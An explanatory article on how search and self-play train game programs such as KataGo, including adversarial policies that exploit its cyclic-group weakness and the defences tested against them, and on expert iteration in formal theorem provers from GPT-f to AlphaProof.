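| Ending | Positions | Weak network | Weak, with search | Strong network | Strong, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 8.9% | 0.24% | 0.25% | 0.003% |
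| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 10.0% | 0.88% | 0.44% | 0.009% |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 7.3% | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0 |
| All six four-piece endings tested | 20,633,233 | 10.0% | 0.83% | 0.23% | 0.003% |

Across the six endings, the strong network made a mistake about once in 430 positions on its own and once in 29,000 with search. With three pieces, it made none with search. Training on search and self-play results therefore led to nearly perfect play in these endings, even though the program never saw the tablebase. Still, 714 mistakes remained in some of the simplest positions in chess. Nobody can run the same test on openings or middlegames, because perfect play there is unknown.

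Search usually corrects the network, but a wrong value estimate can make the search override a correct policy. In one position that Haque and colleagues examined, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The policy network gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability, 35.6% to 34.8%, but the value network rated the king move higher. With up to 1,600 visits, the search chose the king move. It settled on the pawn move only after about 2,700 visits, when it was deep enough to confirm the win. In another position, the search needed about 12,000 visits to choose correctly.

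The strong network also made more mistakes in types of position that are rare in the tablebase, where a position's type is the number of moves needed to force the result. Haque and colleagues did not count how often each type came up in training, but *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) measured this directly in a game small enough to list every position. AlphaZero learned to play that game perfectly, but its values were wrong in many positions it had rarely or never visited. In some of them, it confidently predicted a loss when the player to move could win.

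Such errors don't matter while the program avoids those positions, and when it reaches one, search often corrects the error. But more search is not always enough. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a chess position in which Leela Chess Zero failed to find a forced checkmate after more than a million visits, because its policy network steered the search towards another move. A conventional chess program, which doesn't rely on a learned policy to choose which moves to examine, would typically find the mate almost at once. Self-play may never expose an error like this, since both players share it, but an opponent who knows about it can aim for the position.

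## KataGo: superhuman play with exploitable errors

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find such positions in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. This kind of opponent is called an adversarial policy because it is trained to beat one particular program rather than to play well in general. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to play far better than any human, but amateurs easily beat the adversarial policy.

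### Training against a frozen KataGo

The attacker has the same basic design as KataGo, with a tree search and a network that starts from random weights. But it plays against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it trains only on its own turns because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. In the attacker's search, KataGo's policy network chooses KataGo's moves. The search therefore finds moves that work against KataGo's likely replies, even if a good player would refute them. This requires running KataGo's network on positions the attacker chooses, but it doesn't require access to the network's weights.

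An attacker that starts out playing randomly would lose every game to the full KataGo and learn slowly. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early KataGo network, switched to a stronger one whenever the attacker won often enough, and then gave KataGo more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones can't escape capture. The attacker left stones in KataGo's area, KataGo passed too early, and the attacker passed as well and won on points. After training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute, the attacker won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo without search. When a hand-written rule was added to limit when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 test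 games.

Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker against KataGo with this rule in place, using just under 14% of KataGo's training compute. It found a different weakness, which also worked when they removed the rule again:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

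Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player. At 10 million visits, one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 to 10 million visits, a factor of about 2,400, lowered the attacker's win rate by only 25 percentage points. The win rate at 10 million visits was measured over 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The attacker used 600 visits per move, and more search did not make it stronger.

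### The cyclic attack

In Go, adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate holes is permanently safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A surrounded group without two holes will usually be captured unless it can capture some of the stones around it first.

The attacker starts with a small group in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds this group, which is normally a good plan, with stones that link up into a large ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside, trapping it between the attacker's inner and outer stones. The ring contains so many stones that losing it decides the game. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, KataGo misses many chances to save the ring. For most of the game, its value network estimates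 its chance of winning at more than 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games and used it without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that head start would beat practically any opponent. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another Go program modelled on AlphaZero, with each program using 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way.

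The trained attacker did much worse than the humans against programs that were not used in its training, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search predicts KataGo's replies, so it is less effective when an opponent replies differently, whereas a person who understands the attack can adapt it. The weakness is therefore common to many Go programs, but a sequence of moves that exploits it in one program may not work against another.

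The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every amateur, and amateurs beat the attacker. An Elo rating cannot represent this cycle because it gives each player a single number, so KataGo's rating would not have revealed the weakness. Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited it in the program's first years of public use.

### Three defences and their new attackers

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 of its test games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings of stones.

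In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. They trained new attackers against each, since a defence that stops only old attackers is of little use.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions (KataGo, December 2023) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
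| Added positions (KataGo, December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions (KataGo, December 2023) | Cyclic, same attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions (KataGo, May 2024) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Repeated attack and defence | Cyclic, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Repeated attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Repeated attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
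| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The first defence added more positions to KataGo's training as Go players found new kinds of ring. The "gift" attacker used only 6% of KataGo's training compute to find a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. Tseng and colleagues also report that a retrained cyclic attacker won 92% of its games after training with 8% of the compute used for the defence.

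KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to its training data in February 2024. The May 2024 network still lost 56% of its games to another cyclic attacker when searching with 65,536 visits. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that the December 2023 network lost 27% to the previous cyclic attacker at the same amount of search. The extra positions did not remove the vulnerability, but these results don't show that they made KataGo weaker, because the two attackers also differed.

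For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new KataGo. The attacker was the opponent in 18% of KataGo's training games, and the rest were self-play. With at least 16 visits per move, each new KataGo usually beat every earlier attacker. But the last attacker, trained with 26% of KataGo's compute, beat the last KataGo in up to 90% of games. A separate attacker that had not trained against the intermediate versions needed less than 5% of KataGo's compute, but its attack almost stopped working when KataGo searched more.

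The third defence replaced the convolutional networks used by KataGo and its relatives with a vision transformer. Convolutional networks analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test might fail on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one through its own self-play until it reached the level of top human professionals at 32,768 visits. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

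### Why exact results left the error in place

KataGo's value network learns from exact final results, but those results come from games between two copies of the same program. If both copies wrongly rate a ring of stones as safe, neither will try to capture it. The ring then survives and its owner usually wins, so the correctly recorded result supports the wrong estimate.

Suppose Black can win the game by forcing the capture of White's ring, so the position's true value for White is −1. If Black finds the right moves in only 2% of the self-play games that reach the position and White wins the rest, White's average result is 0.98 − 0.02 = +0.96. A value network that learned these labels perfectly would predict an almost certain win for White.

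Such positions may also be too rare to affect training much. A network that estimates +1 where every label is −1 has a squared error of 4. If one in 100,000 training positions has this error, together they add only 0.00004 to the average loss, so a tiny improvement on ordinary positions would reduce the loss more than correcting these errors.

Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The proofs assume that each player finds the best reply to the other's strategy, which here would include capturing the ring. KataGo instead searches for better replies using the same network that makes the mistake, so self-play can correct only the mistakes that KataGo already knows how to exploit.

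The experiments establish parts of this explanation. KataGo's value estimates are badly wrong in games against the attacker, and search corrects them too late. Training on particular rings protects against attackers that use those rings. The transformer has the same weakness, so convolutional networks cannot be the whole cause.

Self-play remains a conjectured cause of these errors. Tseng and colleagues call it a likely remaining candidate but allow that the cause could be deep learning more generally. Neither team trained a strong program without self-play, which would help distinguish between the two explanations.

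A shortage of examples cannot fully explain the errors either. In the nine-round defence, nearly a fifth of KataGo's games were against an attacker that made rings, yet new attackers still won with rings of a slightly different size or with different stones inside. A human who can defend against one of these variants can defend against the others about equally well, but the networks seem to learn each kind of ring separately. Wang and colleagues found that a few of one network's internal signals changed sharply when they altered a single stone to break a ring. Training on cyclic positions had changed the same signals. This shows where the network registers something about rings, but not why it misjudges them.

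Both teams suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two such methods in a different two-player game. They generally produced players that were harder to exploit than one pretrained alone. But when the researchers froze each player and trained a new opponent against it, every player eventually lost more than half of its games to that opponent.

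### Average strength and the cost of an attack

None of this matters much to most KataGo users, who want to know the best move in a normal game. KataGo remains much better at that than any human. When it played Shin Jinseo, the strongest human professional, in 2026, Shin received a two-stone head start and extra time to make the chances roughly equal (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026). In mid-2026 KataGo gained a transformer network of its own, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* describes stronger analysis with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That evidence concerns ordinary games, and the earlier transformer's losses show that a network can be strong in those games and still have the cyclic weakness. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says that Go programs still struggle with circular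 groups, among other things.

The defences also increased the compute needed for attacks. Against the undefended KataGo, the original attacker improved rapidly as Wang and colleagues increased KataGo's search. Against the version from the nine-round defence, the separately trained attacker stopped improving after about 1,400 GPU days and won 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much compute.

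Blocking an attack takes much less compute than finding it. In the nine-round defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a full defence may be possible if researchers can find a large enough variety of attacks with little compute.

The compute needed to find an attack is a poor measure of safety against people, however. Once an attacking program has found one, a player can study its games and use the idea with almost no compute. A human expert reproduced attacks on the defended KataGo networks and on the transformer.

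### Nim and the parity rule

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. Each move takes one or more counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning the same moves are open to both players. It has a short, complete solution. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, the player to move is in a losing position exactly when every column contains an even number of ones.

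Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Three of the column totals are odd, so the player to move can win. The only winning move takes seven counters from the heap of 9. That leaves 2, or 0010 in binary, and the column totals become 0, 2, 2 and 4.

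Parity, which is whether a count is odd or even, can't be guessed from seeing only part of what is being counted. If every heap has one counter, the player to move wins when the number of heaps is odd. Someone who can see all but one of the places where a heap might be therefore knows nothing about who is winning. In chess or Go, a view of most of the board usually gives a good idea of who is ahead.

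In *Impartial Games*, Bei Zhou and Søren Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. Its value network identified the winning side in 90% of positions with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and close to 50% with seven, which is no better than guessing. On seven heaps the policy network was also close to random, yet the program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training.

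Search could not always make up for the network's errors. In the position above, the five-heap program's policy network assigned a probability of 97.4% to taking eight counters from the last heap, which loses. In more than 4 million visits, the search visited the winning move about nine times. The value network correctly rated the position after the favoured move as bad, but the exploration bonus for the winning move was so small that the search rarely selected it.

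Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A "champion" gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, perhaps by steering every game into familiar positions. An "expert" finds the best move in any position that can arise. Their five-heap program was close to a champion, since it was almost certain of the right first move, but it was not an expert. KataGo is not an expert either, and the cyclic attacker wins by steering the game into positions unfamiliar to KataGo.

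Zhou and Riis tested whether the networks or self-play caused the trouble in Nim by replacing the networks with a lookup table that stores a separate policy and value for every position. With the same training on five heaps, the table's policy was about twice as accurate as the network's, but its values were about equally accurate, which suggests that the network mainly caused bad move choices. In a second test, they gave each player separate heaps, which removes parity from the game. The program learned to play well within ten rounds, but the best strategy in this version is to take one counter at a time, so it may have been easy for reasons unrelated to parity.

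*Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (Riis, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for the difficulty. Networks can learn to recognise a clear majority of ones, but computing parity requires telling neighbouring counts apart, and Riis argues that networks cannot learn to do this with limited numerical precision and noisy data. Self-play produces many noisy labels, especially early in training. Zhou and Riis do not claim that mastering Nim this way is impossible. They used a small network that reads the heaps in order, although the order is irrelevant to the game, and they suggest that a network that ignores order might learn better.

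### Correct moves as training labels

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested another impartial game, Chomp. Players take turns choosing a square on a grid, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. On square boards, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to that corner and then mirroring the opponent's moves. In test games on these boards, the AlphaZero-style program always chose a winning move when one existed. No such simple rule covers other rectangles. On the 9×10 and 10×11 boards, the program's first move was wrong in all 60 test games per board. Over whole games, it chose a winning move on 61% of the turns where one existed on the 9×10 board, and 47% on the 10×11 board.

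Riis had proposed showing the network several recent positions instead of only the current one, but this did not help in Chomp. Kong and colleagues then left the self-play and search unchanged and added labels from a perfect solver marking the correct moves in training positions. The share of correct choices rose to 95% on the 9×10 board and 100% on the 10×11 board. In positions reached by random moves on the larger board, it rose from 14 out of 35 to 29 out of 35.

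The network could therefore represent much better play than it had learned from self-play alone. On these boards, the labels seem to have been the main obstacle, not the network, in contrast to what Zhou and Riis concluded about Nim. Game results were exact with or without the solver, but only the solver could label a winning move that neither player had found.

In Connect Four, the same addition raised agreement with a perfect solver only from 79% to 85%, and all 60 test games contained at least one mismatch. Some mismatches may have been harmless, because the solver ranks quick wins above slow ones.

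## Training provers on a fixed list of statements

In self-play, a game program plays against a copy of itself, so it wins about half its games whether it is weak or strong. A prover has no opponent. It works through a fixed list of statements, and nothing adjusts their difficulty as it improves. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that when a statement is too hard, there is no obvious way to get easier ones to try first.

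A failed proof attempt also provides less to learn from than a lost game of Go, which still gives a result to train the value network and visit shares to train the policy network. The failed search contains no complete proof to imitate, and the goals it left open may be false or just too hard for the current model.

Finally, the choice of steps is unlimited. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, but a tactic is a piece of text, and it can contain formulas that appear nowhere in the goal. Polu and colleagues' prover solved a problem from the 1964 International Mathematical Olympiad about the sides a, b and c of a triangle:

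a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc

Its whole proof is one tactic, `nlinarith`, which tries to derive an inequality by combining known ones. The tactic needs extra facts such as (b − a)² ≥ 0, which the problem doesn't mention, so the model had to come up with them.

### GPT-f

GPT-f, an OpenAI prover, handles the unlimited choice by having a language model write the steps. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) trained it on a library of about 38,000 proofs in Metamath, a proof language with very simple rules. A Metamath proof of 3 + 2 = 5 uses the intermediate term 4 + 1, which is hard to find mechanically but which a language model can guess.

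For each goal, the model writes 32 candidate steps. The checker rejects the invalid ones, and the others lead to new goals. The search then turns to the goal whose steps so far have the highest combined probability. This favours short proofs, because every extra step lowers the probability.

Polu and Sutskever then ran two rounds of a loop like expert iteration. They added the prover's own proofs to the training data and trained the model to predict whether a search would prove a given goal. The share of validation theorems the model proved rose from 42.6% to 47.2%, but only to 43.2% without the predictions. With a longer search, the final version proved 56.2% of the test theorems, compared with 21.2% for the previous best system.

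### Expert iteration in Lean

Polu and colleagues moved to Lean, where one tactic can replace many Metamath steps. They used a best-first search, which repeats three steps up to 512 times:

1. Take the open goal with the highest estimated value.
2. Have the language model write eight tactics for it.
3. Run the tactics in Lean and add any new goals to the queue.

The value estimates how short the remaining proof is. The model assigns probabilities to 11 buckets. Bucket 0 is for goals that the search fails to prove, bucket 1 is for proofs of more than 20 tactics, and bucket 10 is for the shortest proofs. The value is the average bucket, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A goal with an even chance of being in bucket 0 or bucket 10 therefore has a value of 0.5, the same as a goal certain to be in bucket 5. Using this estimate instead of a prediction of success or failure raised pass@1, the share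 of statements proved in one attempt, only slightly, from 55.6% to 56.3% on theorems held out from mathlib, Lean's main library.

In each round the prover attempts every statement on the list. The proofs it finds become training data for writing tactics, and goals that a successful search visited but did not prove become examples for bucket 0. Failed searches contribute no data. Each round starts again from the same initial model and trains it on all the data collected so far.

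The first list consisted of about 25,000 mathlib statements. The starting model had already trained on human proofs of them, but over eight rounds the number of statements proved still rose from 17,390 to 19,476, and the average proof shrank from 4.8 tactics to 4.0. On the held-out theorems, pass@1 rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. Each doubling of the number of rounds improved results by roughly the same amount.

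More search would also have proved more theorems without any training, so Polu and colleagues ran a second loop that kept searching with the first model. The total number of held-out theorems proved grew faster with expert iteration. This held even when the search-only loop was given the extra compute that expert iteration used on training and on the training statements, though they estimated this by extrapolation instead of running the longer search.

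### How an unordered list becomes a curriculum

A second experiment used statements of known difficulty. A program generated 5,600 inequalities by combining standard ones, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, up to six levels deep. The prover started with mathlib and proofs of 100 other inequalities, all one level deep. Expert iteration proved six of the 800 statements at six levels, while the search-only loop proved none.

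The prover attempts all the inequalities in the first round and proves mostly the easy ones. Training on these proofs makes it more likely to prove slightly harder statements, because their proofs use many of the same steps. A prover that can break down an inequality two levels deep needs to learn only a little more to handle one three levels deep. The new proofs then enter the training data and help with the next level, so nobody had to sort the inequalities by difficulty.

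Polu and colleagues applied the same idea to miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 school and competition problems split equally between validation and test sets. They wrote 327 similar problems in Lean by hand, without proofs, and added them to the list. Pass@64 is the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Statements in the loop | Validation, pass@1 | Validation, pass@64 | Test, pass@1 | Test, pass@64 |
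|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 28.5% | 41.2% | 25.9% | 33.6% |
| mathlib, eight rounds | 31.3% | 44.1% | 27.2% | 35.2% |
| mathlib, inequalities and the 327 problems, eight rounds | 33.6% | 47.3% | 29.6% | 36.6% |

The validation score rose steadily across rounds, but the run gained only three percentage points on the test set, or about seven problems, with 64 attempts per problem. The run took about 2,000 GPU-days. Polu and colleagues thought the main limitation was that the prover could seldom chain more than two or three difficult steps.

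Later systems have surpassed these scores. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2025 system, Seed-Prover, that solved 243 of the 244 test problems, and *MechMath* (2026) reports 242. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) finds that most miniF2F problems no longer separate strong provers. The early runs still show how a loop with a sound checker can slow down.

### Where the compute went in InternLM2.5-StepProver

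In *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran expert iteration on Lean-Workbook-Plus, a list of about 82,000 statements translated by machine from natural language. Some of the statements were false, so the prover also searched for a proof of each statement's negation. The first round allowed at most 50 seconds per problem, and later rounds allowed up to an hour.

| Outcome | Statements | CPU days | Average CPU time per statement |
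|---|---|---|---|
| Proved or disproved | 14,075 (17.0%) | 331 (1.5%) | 34 minutes |
| Neither | 68,200 (83.0%) | 21,033 (98.5%) | 7.4 hours |

The prover proved 13.1% of the statements, up from 9.5% for an earlier version, and disproved 3.9%. It spent 98.5% of the compute on the remaining statements, which produced no proofs to train on.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much CPU time each solved statement needed. Many needed almost none. Between about three and eight hours, the number of solved statements fell by roughly the same factor with each additional hour. Longer proofs were also rarer and took more time on average. Wu and colleagues expect the unsolved statements to need longer proofs and much more search.

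### The arithmetic of rare successes

If a prover's pass rate on a statement is q, the first proof takes 1/q attempts on average. The chance of at least one proof in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Pass rate q | Average attempts to first proof | Chance of a proof in 100 attempts | Chance in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | nearly 100% |
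| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

With ten times as many attempts, a prover can start proving statements in the next row. If a list had equally many statements in every row, each tenfold increase in compute would add about the same number of proofs. GPT-f did slightly worse than that, as its gain shrank with each doubling of attempts. When Polu and Sutskever repeatedly doubled the attempts per theorem from 2 to 32, the share of the validation set it proved rose from 42.9% to 47.3%, 51.3%, 54.1% and 56.5%.

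Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues worked out the general case in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). Suppose that for small q, the density of statements with pass rate q is proportional to q^(b−1), so a smaller b means more statements with pass rates near zero. Once most statements are solved, the share still unsolved after k attempts per statement falls in proportion to k^(−b). Halving that share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is four times as many for b = 0.5 and about a thousand times as many for b = 0.1.

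Expert iteration can do better than this because training raises the pass rates, but it needs new proofs to train on. Suppose each of the 68,200 unsolved statements had a pass rate of one in a million. A hundred attempts at each would take 6.8 million searches and yield about seven proofs. Adding seven proofs to the 14,000 in the training data would hardly change the model, so the next round would yield about as few.

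Gaps in difficulty make this worse. Suppose a good batch of new proofs raises the pass rate on somewhat harder statements tenfold. A statement with a pass rate of 0.1% rises to 1%, and a hundred attempts will probably solve it. A statement at one in a million rises only to one in 100,000, which is still out of reach. It would need several more such increases, and each requires new proofs of statements of intermediate difficulty. If the list has no such statements, the loop stops making progress. Similarly, in the star-shaped network task, easier examples helped only when they were close enough to the hard ones. Polu and colleagues suspected such a gap in their 327 problems because the prover solved only 100.

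### A plateau that the list doesn't fully explain

Newer provers show the same slowdown. *OptProver* (2026), which extends a competition prover to optimization theory, gained most in its first round of expert iteration and less in each later one. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports the argument that expert iteration alone soon plateaus because successes are rare.

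The fixed list may not be the only reason progress levels off. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, trained a prover on about 3 million machine-translated statements, with about 10 million searches per round, and its progress still levelled off. They think the model had settled into one style of proof and lost the ability to find others.

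To fix this, they had the best prover solve all the old problems again, which often gave shorter proofs. They kept only the most informative steps, dropping those the model already rated as likely and those it rated as very unlikely. Then they trained a fresh copy of the original base model on the remaining steps. Its miniF2F score was lower at first, but after more rounds it passed the old peak. This suggests that gaps in the list were not the whole problem, because restarting on the same kind of problems helped. A model with one fixed style can have a pass rate near zero on a statement that a more varied model would sometimes prove.

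### Critics and subgoals

A better search can raise the pass rate without new statements. Wu and colleagues trained a critic, a model that scores unfinished proofs, on pairs of states taken from earlier searches. They trained it to score later states on a successful path above earlier ones, and states on the path above alternatives that did not lead to a proof. Proofs found with the critic averaged 4.44 steps, compared with 1.66 for ordinary best-first search. With 256 passes per problem, using the critic for half of them raised the miniF2F test score from 59.4% to 65.9%.

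Dividing a proof into lemmas helps in a different way, by letting the prover save partial progress. Suppose a proof has six parts and the prover gets each one right 10% of the time, independently. A complete proof then takes about a million attempts. If the proof is split into two lemmas of three parts, and the prover can save a finished lemma, each lemma takes about a thousand attempts. *Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this, in which the number of attempts depends mainly on the largest remaining piece. Finding useful lemmas is the hard part. Xin and colleagues gave that job to a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their miniF2F test score rose from 86.1% to 95.1%. Some of that gain therefore came from a model that their training loop had not produced.

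### Training on repairs of failed proofs

A third remedy uses failed attempts. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) trained provers to correct failed proofs using Lean's error messages. They expected repairs to carry over between problems because different proofs often fail in the same way. For one prover on miniF2F, three kinds of error message made up just over half of all errors.

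To create the first examples, they paired a wrong proof with a correct one of the same statement and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet explain how to turn the first into the second. During expert iteration, the prover then attempted each problem and kept repairing its latest failure until Lean accepted the proof or the budget ran out. They added the successful repairs to the training data, along with an equal number of proofs that had worked the first time.

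The table shows results for Goedel-Prover-V2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Li and colleagues used 660 problems from PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from a university mathematics competition. Every repair counts as an attempt.

| Version | miniF2F test, 64 attempts | PutnamBench, 64 attempts | PutnamBench, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | 32 solved | 41 solved |
| Trained only on direct solutions | 84.8% | 28 solved | 44 solved |
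| Trained on repairs | 84.4% | 63 solved | 104 solved |
| Trained on repairs, with a critic | 86.9% | 63 solved | 110 solved |

The version trained only on direct solutions had about 43,000 examples and the repair version had 22,400, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Repairs helped much more on PutnamBench than on miniF2F, where new attempts already solved most problems.

According to Li and colleagues, repairing a failed proof is worthwhile when the repair is more likely to succeed than a new attempt. In their random search, 64 attempts consist of about five new proofs and 59 repairs. If a new proof succeeds 0.1% of the time and a repair 1%, the search has about a 45% chance of solving the problem, compared with 6% for 64 new proofs.

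Some errors remain very hard to repair. On the hardest miniF2F problems, the prover fixed 4% of the errors in which Lean could not infer a missing piece of information. It fixed only 0.07% of the errors in which a tactic for linear inequalities found no proof, although these made up a quarter of the errors in its training data. A failed proof becomes training data only if the prover eventually repairs it, so a statement that it never solves still adds no training data.

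Logical Intelligence reports on its *Aleph prover* page that its system had solved all 672 PutnamBench problems by August 2026, using about 18 lemmas per proof at an average cost of $74 per problem.

Critics, lemmas and repairs help a prover solve more of the statements already on its list. Other systems also enlarge the list, either by translating far more problems by machine or by having a model write new statements of suitable difficulty.

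## AlphaProof: millions of translated problems and training on variants of one problem

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean, as an agent inspired by AlphaZero. AlphaProof trained on about 80 million statements that a language model had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical writing. When a problem is too hard for the trained prover, a language model writes variants of it, and AlphaProof trains on them before returning to the original.

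### Translating a million problems

Mathematicians have written far more problems in ordinary language than in Lean, so DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini, its general language model, to translate problem statements into Lean, a task called autoformalization. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports about one million original problems. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports 80 million formal statements, or about 80 per problem.

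A wrong translation usually does little harm in training. If the translator leaves out the condition that n is positive, the result is a different problem, which may be easier, harder or false. But Lean checks each proof against the formal statement, so any proof it accepts is still a correct training example. Wrong translations mainly waste compute on statements that are trivial or can't be proved.

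### The network and its search

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, the network trained first on 300 billion tokens, then briefly on 300,000 steps from human proofs in mathlib, and finally by reinforcement learning. Each human step pairs a proof state with the tactic a person used there. In the main reinforcement learning run, these steps made up 10% of the training examples, and the rest came from a store of up to 60 million steps that the prover had generated. AlphaProof's policy network learns from proofs that Lean has accepted, not from visit shares as AlphaZero's did.

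At each new proof state, the network proposes six tactics, and the search samples more tactics at states it visits often. Unlike a move in Go, a tactic can split a goal into several, all of which need proofs. For example, induction on n leaves one goal for the first case and another for the step from n to n + 1.

Suppose a tactic leaves three goals. Two are easy and have an estimated value of 1, while the third is false and has a value of 0. The average, 0.67, would make the tactic look promising even though the proof can't succeed. According to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by the co-author Julian Schrittwieser, the search instead passes back the value of the hardest goal, which here is 0.

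The hardest goal's value would be too optimistic as an estimate of the chance of proving all the goals. If two independent goals each have a 50% chance of success, the chance of proving both is only 25%. The value makes more sense as a measure of how much of the proof remains, because the longest branch determines how deep the search has to go.

One of AlphaProof's published proofs is for a problem from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Given a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1, the task is to prove that

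(a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1

The proof has two main steps. The first applies the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, using a, b, c and d both as the numbers and as their weights. This shows that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d², which removes the variable exponents. The second uses `nlinarith`, the tactic from the triangle problem, with hints that include the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a.

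### Which statements to try, and how long to search

InternLM2.5-StepProver used 98.5% of its compute on statements it never settled. AlphaProof limits this kind of waste by giving each statement a weight that determines how likely the training program is to choose it.

| Status of the statement | Weight |
|---|---|
| Interesting | 1 |
| Undecided | 0.1 |
| Fully proved | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

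"Interesting" statements are presumably those that the prover proves on some attempts but not on others. Training can most easily raise the pass rate on these statements. If a list had 100,000 interesting statements, a million undecided ones and 10 million fully proved ones, the interesting and undecided groups would each receive about 48% of the attempts, and the fully proved group about 5%.

The amount of search also depends on earlier attempts. A statement starts with 250 visits, and each failure raises its allowance by 17%, up to a maximum of 16,000. It reaches the maximum after 27 failures, which together use about 100,000 visits, compared with 432,000 if each of those attempts had used the maximum. The prover therefore uses little search on easy statements and can improve over many rounds of training before it searches heavily on a hard one.

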